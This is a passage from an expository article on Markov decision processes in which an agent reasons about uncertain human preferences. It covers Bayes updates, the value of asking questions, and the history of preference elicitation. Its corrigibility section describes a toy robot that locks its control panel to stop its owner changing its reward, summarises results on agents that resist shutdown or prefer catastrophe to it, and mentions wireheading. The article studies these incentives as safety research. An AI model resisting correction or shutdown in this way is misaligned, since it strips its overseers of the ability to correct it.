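# Markov decision processes that include the agent's beliefs about human preferences

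## Rewards, hidden preferences and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices, which can affect its environment. The standard model includes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the agent looks for the course of action with the highest total score. What people want from the agent must be built into the reward function before the agent starts. In a variant of the model, the agent instead starts with several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. It bases its decisions on both the state of the environment and its current belief about which candidate is right. The same action, such as shredding a sheet of paper, can then be worth taking under one belief but not under another.

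The reason to model an agent's beliefs about human preferences is that people are bad at writing reward functions. Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning* that chess is an easy case, since a designer can assign 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. In other problems, small errors can be ruinous. In his main example, an agent can reach a valuable goal only through a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1 for each step spent there. Suppose a designer knows that the stepping stone leads somewhere good and gives it a reward of one twentieth of the goal's value. If the goal is valuable enough and returning to it takes long enough, the best policy under the designer's rewards is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst policy under the true rewards. Van Roy also retells the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold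 and got his wish. A genie less sure of what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant to include food.

### Markov decision processes

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing from remembering earlier states and actions. The agent may be unsure what an action will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

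A policy assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less: a reward t steps away carries the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. (One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the whole run ends.) The highest value that any policy can achieve from s, written V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

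V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The equation has exactly one solution, and an agent that always picks the maximising action behaves optimally. A standard way to find the solution is to set V to 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

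A robot can either shred some papers on a desk or leave them there. Shredding is worth +10 if the owner wants the papers discarded and −20 if the owner wants them kept; leaving them is worth 0. If the robot knows that the owner wants them discarded, this is an ordinary MDP with two states, papers on the desk and papers in shreds. No further reward follows shredding, so the second state has value 0. Shredding at once earns 10, while waiting one step first earns γ × 10, which is 9 if γ is 0.9, so the robot shreds at once. If it knows that the owner wants the papers kept, it leaves them, because 0 is better than −20.

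Now suppose the robot does not know whether the owner wants the papers discarded, and assigns probability p to the owner wanting them discarded. The expected reward for shredding is then 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. This is +7 at p = 0.9, −5 at p = 0.5, and zero at p = 2/3. The expected reward changes with p even though shredding has the same physical effect in every case.

### Hidden facts and Bayes' rule

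A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that cannot see everything relevant. It keeps the four parts of an MDP and adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The agent sees these observations instead of the state itself, and it maintains a belief b, a probability distribution over possible states.

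Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way; a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. At the start the robot gives each of the three ordinary cells a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. The move would have put a third of the probability on the goal cell, so the robot sets that to zero and rescales the rest, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four cells. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has never observed its position, but it now has a fairly good idea of where it is. It can also discard the record of its moves, because the belief contains everything in that record that is relevant to its position.

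The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. For a hidden quantity θ and an observation o:

new b(θ) = P(o | θ) × old b(θ) / P(o)

Each possibility gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted what the agent saw, and dividing by P(o) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The hidden information in the desk example is a fact about a person, θ, rather than a place as in the corridor example. θ is either "discard" or "keep", and it determines the owner's reward function. This changes the formal model only slightly. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses the name "uncertain-reward MDP" for an MDP with a set of possible reward parameters, a reward function for each, and a prior distribution over starting states and parameters. The parameter stays fixed while the agent acts, and the agent has to infer its value.

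In practice the change is larger, because the robot has no sensor that can measure θ. It has to infer θ from what the owner does, which requires a likelihood model, an assumption about how probable each human action is under each θ. Suppose p is 0.5 and the owner puts a dirty coffee cup down on the papers. If the robot assumes that people do this to nine in ten piles they mean to discard and to one in ten they mean to keep, Bayes' rule gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), so p rises to 0.9 and the value of shredding rises from −5 to +7. If it assumes a messier owner, who would put a cup on six in ten of the piles they mean to keep, p rises only to 0.6. Shredding is then worth −2, so the robot leaves the papers alone. *Human irrationality* expresses the assumption as a "planner", a function that takes a reward parameter and returns the behaviour of a human who has it. A rational human's planner always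 returns the behaviour with the highest expected reward, while an irrational human's planner returns something worse for at least one parameter. If the robot assumes the wrong planner, it can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Two ways for reward to depend on belief

The robot earns no reward for believing something, even though the formula 30p − 20 contains its belief. The phrase "reward depends on belief" can mean two different things, and much of the confusion about these models comes from treating them as the same.

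On one reading the reward is an average over a hidden fact. Each candidate reward function scores the action, and the agent weights each score by the probability of that candidate:

R(s, b, a) = Σ b(θ) R_θ(s, a)

This belief-weighted reward is linear in b; at the desk it is a straight line from −20 to +10. The owner eventually gets one of those two values, depending on θ, and the belief-weighted reward is only what the robot expects. Kaelbling and colleagues noted that this looks odd in a POMDP, where "the agent appears to be rewarded for merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the probabilities match how often each state occurs and the average is the true expected reward. The answer is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. If the robot is wrong about coffee cups, 30p − 20 is still what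 it expects, but the owner may do much worse.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall the well-known result that an MDP agent can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average without changing its behavior, provided it can learn nothing more about the reward. A robot whose belief will stay at p = 0.5 can therefore give shredding a reward of −5 and ignore θ. The belief has to be part of the state only when later evidence might change it, which is also when asking the owner can be useful.

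On the other reading, the reward depends on the belief itself. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues allow the reward to be any function of b, so it can include a bonus for certainty. Their main example is negative entropy, which measures how concentrated a distribution is. For the desk robot it is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 0.53 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, because it does not depend on which answer the robot is confident in or whether that answer is right.

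Suppose p moves from 0.5 to 0.9 while the papers stay on the desk. Under the belief-weighted reward, the robot earns 0, because leaving the papers is worth 0 whatever the owner wants. Under the entropy bonus, it earns 0.53 without having done anything for anyone. A designer may want this in a surveillance system, whose job is to gather information. But the entropy bonus also makes wireheading possible, in which an agent collects reward by interfering with the source of the reward instead of doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs* (2024) describes this as a danger of expressing people's preferences as reward functions on belief states.

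### Corrigibility and the fixed reward function

Much of the interest in agents with uncertain rewards comes from the hope that they will accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have incentives to resist. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs or reports broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct both it and any new agents it builds.

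Corrigibility is, at its core, a disposition to accept correction, including shutdown, without resisting or manipulating the people who do the correcting, but usage varies. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses the narrower idea of a "shutdownable" agent, one that shuts down when people want it to. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the term more broadly, to include helping people stay informed, clarify their own preferences and remain in control of their resources.

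Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three reasons for developers to want this: they specified the goal wrongly, the system generalised badly from its training, or they have since changed their minds.

An agent with a fixed, known reward function has no reason of its own to let people correct it. Suppose the desk robot's rule is that shredding is worth +10, regardless of θ. The shredder takes a minute to warm up. During that minute the owner, who wants the papers kept, starts to install a new rule under which shredding is worth −20. If the robot allows the change, the papers stay on the desk, which is worth 0 under the old rule. If it locks its control panel, which carries a penalty of 2, and then shreds, the outcome is worth 8 under the old rule, ignoring discounting. The robot is still running the old rule when it chooses, so it locks the panel.

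Even if the robot understands that the owner never meant it to shred these papers, its behaviour doesn't change, because the rule attaches no reward to the owner's intention. Soares and colleagues make the same point about any agent maximising a utility function U. If the agent learns that its programmers intended a different function, it still uses U to judge a proposed change to that function, and so rates the change as bad.

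Hudson turns the idea into a test for any goal in an MDP, where a goal is a reward function together with a discount factor. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if the goal were guaranteed to persist through any legitimate attempt to change it. The desk robot fails this test because, if its rule were guaranteed to persist, it would warm up the shredder and leave the panel alone, for a score of 10. It gives up points for the lock only because a correction is coming.

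A designer could raise the penalty for using the lock from 2 to 200. Soares and colleagues consider this a poor approach because the robot would still have a reason to look for any means of resistance that the designer had failed to penalize. Setting γ to 0 works better here, since a robot that values only the present minute's reward gains nothing from a lock that helps it in the next. But it also has no reason to warm up a shredder, and Hudson notes that such short-sighted goals often improve corrigibility but reduce performance.

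Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shows that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for an agent with a shutdown button across a certain class of POMDPs. The conditions are that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not prevent the pressing, does not cause it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. The POMDPs in this class have a shutdown action that yields 0 reward forever after, an action that lets the agent overwrite its own rewards with a high constant, and catastrophic states to which the reward function mistakenly gives positive rewards. An agent that maximizes total reward will therefore choose catastrophe over shutdown. Much of this conclusion follows from assuming that the reward function is wrong about catastrophes. Still, people most need to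 be able to intervene when the reward function is wrong.

The incentive does not make every system hard to shut down. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information that anyone could shut it down and no way to prevent it. Christiano gives another exception, an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It will turn off when the overseer presses the button, because that is what the overseer prefers at that moment. Instead of a fixed rule about papers, this agent has a goal that depends on what a person wants, and it has to find out what that is.

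Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether uncertainty about that goal is enough to make an agent accept correction. Soares and colleagues considered the proposal in 2015 and rejected it, arguing that the agent would still resist attempts to correct how it works out what people want. A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the off-switch game, a model with one human, one robot and a switch, to argue that uncertainty about the objective was what earlier designs lacked.

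## Putting the belief into the state, 1975–2014

The mathematics of acting on uncertain preferences began as a model of people who are unsure of their own tastes, about forty years before the argument over AI off switches.

### Learning one's own tastes

Classical decision theory assumes that people know their own utility function, a numerical score for how much they like each outcome. Cyert and DeGroot first dropped this assumption in 1975, and did so again in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987). In their model, a person starts out unsure of the function and learns it from experience. A shopper who tries a new brand gets the product and also learns about their own tastes, which helps on later trips. Cyert and DeGroot describe this exploration as an investment that yields information.

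Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, points out that people behave this way all the time. Buyers who knew how much they would like a car would have no reason to test drive it, and companies would have no reason to hand out free samples. Houlding's running example is a woman who has to choose between an apple and a banana for lunch and has never eaten a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. If she will only ever buy one lunch, she should take the apple, because the banana is worth 4 on average. If she will buy ten, she can try a banana on the first day and then stick with whichever fruit she likes better. The ten lunches are then worth 80 in total if she likes bananas and 45 if she doesn't, an average of 62.5, compared with 50 for ten apples.

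The evidence that real shoppers plan like this is modest. Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane examined three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. They compared a model of shoppers who consider what a purchase will teach them with a model of shoppers who consider only the next wash, and the forward-looking model did slightly better.

Houlding calls a person's unknown tastes a "state of mind" and writes them as θ. Each θ has its own utility function, and the adaptive utility of an outcome is the average of these functions, weighted by the person's belief about θ. This is the belief-weighted reward, with the person's own tastes as the unknown. The true tastes stay fixed in this model, so the adaptive utility of an outcome changes only when the belief does.

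### The problem of scale

Averaging utility functions raises a problem that Cyert and DeGroot did not discuss. Multiplying a utility function by 3 doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it makes the function count three times as much in the average.

Houlding gives a small example with two decisions and two equally likely states of mind. Under θ₁ the decisions are worth 2 and 4, and under θ₂ they are worth 1 and 0. The averages are 1.5 and 2, so the second decision wins. Multiplying the θ₂ values by 3 changes the averages to 2.5 and 2, so the first decision wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

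The desk robot has the same problem. An owner who wants the papers kept prefers leaving them to shredding them, whether the loss is 20 or 5. But with a loss of 5 the robot should shred once p is above 1/3, and with a loss of 20 it should wait until p is above 2/3. So the numbers +10 and −20 depend on a judgement about how bad losing wanted papers is compared with how good clearing unwanted ones is. The robot can't recover that judgement from the choices an owner makes under either θ alone.

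The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed a fix: assume that one outcome is the best under every θ and another is the worst under every θ, and give each of them the same score throughout. Houlding considers this too strong, since apples might be best under one state of mind and bananas under another. His alternative is to have the person compare pairs, each made up of an outcome and a state of mind. He imagines a patient who might care only about recovering quickly, or might care equally about recovery and side effects. The patient places the best and worst results under the second state of mind on the scale of the first, at 0.7 and 0.2. Those two numbers fix the second function: multiply it by 0.5 and add 0.2. (The thesis prints 0.4 and 0.3, which don't fit its own conditions.)

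Houlding admits that these comparisons are strange, because nobody can choose their own state of mind. He also admits that a person who could make every comparison would already know their preferences, which removes much of the reason for the theory. In practice, somebody has to choose the scale, and the rest of the mathematics takes that choice as given.

### The augmented state

An artificial assistant is in a worse position than Houlding's shopper, who gets to taste the banana. The assistant never experiences its owner's reward, so it has to learn about it from what the owner says and does.

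To model this, start with an ordinary MDP and add θ to the state, which becomes the pair (s, θ). The agent sees s but not θ. Its actions change s with the usual probabilities T(s, a, s′) but don't affect θ. After each action, the agent sees the new state s′ and an observation o, such as an answer to a question. This is a POMDP in which the only hidden part of the state, θ, never changes.

After each observation, the agent uses its likelihood model and Bayes' rule to update its belief from b to b′. The agent learns nothing about θ from the move from s to s′, assuming the physical world works the same way whatever the owner wants.

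In principle, the best action could depend on everything the agent has ever seen. To show that it depends only on s and b, take two different histories that end in the same state with the same belief. The expected reward for an action is the same after both, because it is the belief-weighted reward R(s, b, a), and the history does not appear in it. The chance of each next state and observation is also the same, and so is the belief that would follow. If one step remains, the agent should therefore do the same thing after either history. If two steps remain, the value of the last step depends only on the state and belief at that point, so the same argument works again. One can continue like this back to the first step. (An endless process adds no real difficulty, since discounting makes distant rewards negligible.)

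The pair (s, b) is the augmented state, and it gives the agent an ordinary MDP again, with the following Bellman equation:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) P(o | s, b, a, s′) V(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over next states and observations, and P(o | s, b, a, s′) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing o. A corollary in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to a game in which the human is also a player. In that game, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

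The belief is usually much shorter than the history. Suppose the desk robot gets ten yes-or-no answers, each with the same chance of being wrong. There are 1,024 possible sequences of answers but only 11 possible beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many answers were "discard". Cyert and DeGroot had solved the planning problem for two decisions. Houlding's solution for any number of decisions works backwards from the last one, using the full record of decisions, outcomes and information at each stage. With the augmented state, the same problem can be solved without that record. But b can take a continuum of values, so a computer can't simply list the states and solve the equation for each.

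### What a question is worth

Suppose the desk robot can ask the owner about the papers. The owner always answers truthfully, but the interruption costs 1. Ignoring discounting, the robot has three sensible plans:

| Plan | Worth if the owner wants them discarded | Worth if the owner wants them kept | Average at belief p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the papers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shred at once | 10 | −20 | 30p − 20 |
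| Ask, then do as told | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 |

Asking is better than leaving the papers when p is above 0.1, and better than shredding at once when p is below 0.95. Outside that range, the robot is sure enough that asking isn't worthwhile. No reward function over papers alone would produce this behaviour, since asking does nothing to the papers. The whole benefit of asking comes from the term V(s′, b′), the value of acting later with a better belief.

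The value of information is the expected gain from getting the answer before acting, ignoring any penalty for asking. In the desk example, this is 10p minus the value of the best immediate action. It is 5 at p = 0.5, peaks at about 6.7 at p = 2/3, and falls to 2 at p = 0.9. The peak is at 2/3 because shredding and leaving the papers alone are equally good there, so the answer improves the decision most. At 0.5, the robot knows least about the owner, but it would leave the papers alone, and it would take a fair amount of evidence to change that.

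Now suppose the owner is distracted and gives the right answer only 80% of the time. The robot starts at p = 0.7. The owner says "discard" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which raises p to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. The robot then shreds the papers, with an expected value of about 7.1. The owner says "keep" with probability 0.38, which lowers p to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. The robot then leaves the papers, with a value of 0. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 4.4, or 3.4 after subtracting 1 for asking. Shredding at once is worth 1, so the robot should ask even though the answer may be wrong.

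The two possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to the old one: 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.7. This is always true. Each new belief in θ is P(o | θ) b(θ) / P(o). Multiplying by P(o) cancels the denominator, and summing over all observations gives b(θ), because the probabilities P(o | θ) sum to 1. A robot can expect to learn something from a question, but it can't expect the answer to raise or lower its belief on average, because its current belief should already include any change it expects.

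### Why the value function is convex

The value of each plan in the table is linear in p. The robot picks the plan with the highest value at each p, so the value it can achieve is 0 up to p = 0.1, then 10p − 1 up to p = 0.95, then 30p − 20. This curve is convex because its slope only increases, from 0 to 10 to 30.

The same reasoning works in general. A complete plan specifies what to do after every possible observation, and it has an expected total reward under each θ. Its value at belief b is the average of those totals weighted by b, which is linear in b. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, a 1973 paper by Smallwood and Sondik, proved this for POMDPs with a finite number of steps left. In that case the value function has finitely many linear pieces, and the paper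 gives an algorithm for finding them.

Convexity explains why information is useful. On a convex curve, the average of the values at two points is at least as high as the value at their average. Since the new beliefs average to the old one, a free observation can't lower the value the agent expects. At worst, the observation is useless because every result leads to the same action.

This depends on two assumptions. One is that the reward is linear in the belief; a bonus or penalty for being in some state of belief can break the argument. The other is that the likelihood model is right. Suppose the owner's answers are coin flips, but the robot treats them as 80% reliable. At p = 0.7 it will ask, and then shred if it hears "discard". It hears "discard" half the time, and shredding then earns 1 on average. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for asking, the plan is worth 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. The robot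 would have done better to shred without asking.

### Waiting for information

Sometimes information will arrive without the robot seeking it. If the owner is going to come by in an hour and say what they want, the robot can wait. At p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9 for the hour, waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, compared with 1 for shredding now. If the owner were never coming, the robot should shred. So the visit changes what the robot should do now, even though the robot can't influence it.

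This case settles a disagreement in the adaptive utility literature. Houlding quotes Cyert and DeGroot as saying that information one will later receive about one's tastes will change the best first decision even if that decision doesn't affect the information. He thinks they are mistaken, and that the first decision should change only if it affects what one will learn.

Information that the agent can't influence gives it a reason to wait when acting now would close off options. Suppose a friend will tell the woman tomorrow whether she would like bananas, no matter what she eats today. Houlding is right that she should eat whichever fruit she expects to prefer, because eating an apple today leaves tomorrow's choices as they were. But shredding the papers removes the option of keeping them. Houlding's own equations allow earlier decisions to limit later ones, so his general claim is too strong.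 Cyert and DeGroot also overstate their claim, since the lunch example is an exception to it.

### When no more evidence can arrive

All of this value disappears if the agent will never learn anything more. It can then use the average reward function and ignore θ, like the desk robot whose belief would stay at 0.5. Ramachandran and Amir prove this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Their program watches an expert, forms a belief about the expert's reward function, and chooses its own policy after it has finished watching.

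The proof starts with w(s′), the expected number of times a policy visits state s′ from a given starting state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value under a reward function R is therefore Σ w(s′) R(s′). The weights w(s′) depend on the policy and the physical world but not on R, so averaging this value over the agent's belief about R gives Σ w(s′) R̄(s′), where R̄ is the mean reward function. This is the policy's value in an ordinary MDP with reward R̄. Since this is true of every policy, the best policy for the uncertain agent is the one that would be best if R̄ were known to be correct.

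Treating w as the same for every candidate θ requires that the robot receive no evidence about θ. If the robot can ask a question and act on the answer, the states it visits will depend on θ, so w can no longer be factored out of the average.

A robot that uses the mean reward can act differently from one that assumes the most probable reward function is correct. At p = 0.6 the owner probably wants the papers discarded, so a robot that assumed this would shred them. But the mean reward for shredding is −2, so a robot that uses the mean leaves them alone.

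Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the result to a robot that first learns from a person and then works alone. In their example, a person who needs paperclips and staples can make two items, and a robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two staples, which they would do only if θ were below 1/3. If the robot initially considered every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, its belief is now uniform between 0 and 1/3, and it acts as if θ were 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 on that estimate.

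Here the robot can average θ because the reward is linear in θ. In other cases it has to average the rewards. Suppose someone is comfortable only within a degree of their favourite temperature, which is equally likely to be 18 or 24 degrees. The mean is 21, but a room at 21 degrees is certain to be uncomfortable.

A desk robot that expects to learn nothing more won't ask its owner anything, even though it doesn't know what the owner wants, because each question reduces its reward by 1 and it expects no useful information from the answer.

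### Deciding which questions to ask

Computer scientists took up the idea for programs that give advice. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and may then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more than amniocentesis does, but is more accurate and can be done earlier. The standard advice was for all women over 35 to have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

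Finding out a person's preferences takes time. In the usual method, the standard gamble, an interviewer offers the person a choice between getting some outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst outcome otherwise. The interviewer changes q until the person has no preference between the two, then repeats this for each of the other outcomes. The prenatal model had 108 outcomes, and people get tired of answering so many questions.

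Chajewska and colleagues' program starts by estimating a belief about the woman's utility function from earlier patients. It calculates the value of information for each question it could ask, asks the one with the highest value, updates the belief and works out a new recommendation. It stops once the expected loss is small enough. This loss is the difference in utility between the recommended strategy and the one that would be best for this woman, averaged over the program's current belief.

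The program has to check only a few of the infinitely many possible values of q. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the expected utility of each strategy is a straight line in the utility of any one outcome. The paper proves that the most useful question always puts q at a point where two of these lines cross, which is where the best strategy changes.

The researchers had utility functions from 51 women. They estimated the starting belief from four fifths of the functions and tested the program on the rest, repeating this for each fifth. With a looser stopping rule, the program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter rule, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The first question was easy to answer, because q was on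 average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would be indifferent.

These savings are impressive, but the worst losses were well above average, at 0.28 under the looser rule and 0.087 under the stricter one. The program also used recorded utilities rather than live interviews, and the paper notes that many people give inconsistent answers in such interviews.

### Planning several questions ahead

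Chajewska and colleagues' program considers the value of only one question at a time, which can go wrong even in the desk example. The robot starts at p = 0.7, asks its 80% reliable owner and hears "keep", so p falls to 0.37. If it asks again, there is a 42% chance of hearing "discard", which would bring p back to 0.7, where shredding is worth 1. The expected gain of 0.42 is less than the 1 it loses by asking, so a robot that looks one question ahead stops asking and leaves the papers.

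But a robot back at 0.7 doesn't have to shred immediately. It can ask once more, and that is worth at least 3.4. On this reckoning the second question is worth 0.42 × 3.4 − 1, or about 0.43, so the robot should ask it. (This assumes that the owner's mistakes are independent. An owner who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer twice.)

Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) treats the whole interview with a user as one planning problem. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system can either ask a question or make a final decision. Each question reduces the total reward, and its answer has a known chance of being wrong. A decision ends the interview, and its reward is its expected utility to the user. The Bellman equation determines both what to ask and when to stop. Boutilier acknowledges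 the problem of utility scale and suggests in a footnote that readers troubled by it think of utility as money.

His main example has seven outcomes. Six are arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring ones, with a utility of about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, at about 0.05 each. The system doesn't know which pair the user loves. For each neighbouring pair, one decision produces one of the two outcomes at random. The seventh outcome is safe and has a utility of about 0.75, and the system can choose it with certainty.

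Suppose the system asks whether the user likes outcome 2, and the answer is yes. The pair must now be either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. If the system guesses, it gets 0.95 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, an average of 0.725. This is less than the 0.75 from the safe option, so the answer would not change the system's choice, and a "no" would leave even more possibilities. Since no single question has any value, a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing and takes the safe option. But a second question, about outcome 1, would identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. Each question subtracts only 0.02, so asking both is well worthwhile.

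Boutilier's program had to approximate the solution, because both the utilities and the possible questions are continuous. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the calculation took about three hours on a computer of the time, after which choosing each question took a few hundredths of a second. The average error in the Bellman equation was about 2.5%. Boutilier calls the results preliminary. The program generally asked few questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense, and sometimes it kept asking after it had enough information to decide.

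Boutilier attributes the unnecessary questions to the looseness of the approximation, but one of the program's shortcuts is also wrong. The program calculates what a question is worth for simple beliefs, and a proposition in the paper states that its value for a mixture of beliefs is the weighted average. That would be true if the value function were linear, but it is convex. In the desk example, asking is worth 9 to a robot certain of "discard" and −1 to a robot certain of "keep", so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 6. The true value of asking an 80% reliable owner is about 3.6, even if the robot can repeat the question. The shortcut overestimates the value because it assumes, in effect, that the robot will know θ after one answer. This error may account for some of the unnecessary questions.

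### Helping someone who is already acting

An interview is a convenient case because nothing happens in the world until it is over. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) applies the same approach to helping someone in the middle of a task. It uses a hidden-goal MDP, a model that Fern and Tadepalli introduced in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010). A person chooses a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook, and starts working towards it. The assistant can see the situation and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, the assistant can choose to do nothing, and all rewards are the person's.

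Here θ is the goal g. The likelihood model is the person's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state under each goal. When the person takes action a in state s, the assistant multiplies its belief in each goal by π(a | s, g) and normalizes. The person need not act optimally. Fern and colleagues' assistant starts by assuming that people are more likely to take better actions, then adjusts π to the habits of the person it is helping.

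Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for the assistant is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for these problems. General POMDPs over a short horizon get easier to solve if actions have predictable effects, but hidden-goal MDPs don't, because the person can still behave unpredictably. The proof uses a person whose actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, which Fern and colleagues say is rare in real tasks.

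They get a much better result for a restricted case, in which the person can ignore unhelpful suggestions without penalty and never takes an action that is wrong for the goal. The assistant suggests the action that suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each time the person does something else, at least half of the remaining probability is eliminated. If the suggestion suited at least half, the person's refusal rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, then so did the action the person took instead, since the assistant had picked the most widely suitable one, and the person's action rules out every goal it doesn't suit. With N equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most log₂ N bad suggestions, which means at most seven for 226 folders on a computer.

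In the general case, Fern and colleagues mostly use a rule that scores each action as if the assistant knew the goal, then averages the scores over its belief. The same kind of averaging causes trouble in Boutilier's shortcut, and they acknowledge that it assigns no value to gathering information. For the desk robot at p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, waiting scores 6.3, asking 5.3 and shredding 1, so the robot waits. Waiting scores highest because the rule treats the robot as if it will know the owner's wishes by the next step. If nobody comes, the scores are the same at the next step and the robot waits again, forever.

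The rule works better in Fern and colleagues' tasks because the person keeps acting, which supplies evidence without the assistant having to ask. They tested it with 12 graduate students. In one game, the students moved through a grid of rooms to fetch things while the assistant opened doors for them. The assistant reduced the number of actions by 55% on average, compared with 25% for one that opened doors at random and 78% for one that knew the goal. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the better version of the assistant reduced the number by 64%. The baseline in both games was a perfect player working alone, so the reductions for real people may have been larger.

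Planning further ahead helped a little in simulations of the door game. The deepest search raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but it also increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In a third test, the assistant suggested folders to a simulated user opening and saving files. The user needed 1.23 clicks per file, compared with 1.37 for an earlier program and 2.6 for the Windows default. Part of the improvement came from making new suggestions when the user ignored the old ones, since ignoring a suggestion is also evidence about the user's goal.

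None of these assistants could ask questions, although Fern and colleagues say that the model could easily include them. The model is less able to represent a person who responds to being watched. It treats the person as part of the environment, with habits for the assistant to learn, and so, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it leaves out any incentive the person might have to teach.

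## Paying an agent for what it believes, 2010 onwards

The desk robot and Boutilier's interviewing program value an answer only for what it lets them do next. In 2010 Araya-López and colleagues proposed a model, the ρ-POMDP, that can pay an agent directly for the state of its knowledge. It keeps the states, actions and observations of a POMDP but replaces the reward R(s, a) with a function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action. Only the first term of the Bellman equation changes:

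V(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

If ρ is the belief-weighted reward, the model reduces to an ordinary POMDP, but some goals need a more general ρ. Suppose a robot has to work out where an object is. It can succeed without seeing the object, by checking everywhere else. An ordinary reward function can't reward this, because the current state and action don't show whether the robot knows the answer.

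Araya-López and colleagues anticipate the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-posed problem should need only ordinary rewards. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) adds that a person outside the model, such as a guard watching the cameras, often makes the final decision. This defence suits a program that interviews patients and passes the results to a doctor, but it suits the desk robot less well because the robot does the shredding itself, and the ordinary reward for the papers already gives each question its proper value.

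### Convex and concave rewards

An agent's response to ρ depends on how ρ curves. Suppose the agent has belief b and can make an observation that will change it to one of several new beliefs b′. By Bayes' rule, the new beliefs average to b. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curves, then gives:

- E[ρ(b′)] ≥ ρ(b) if ρ is convex
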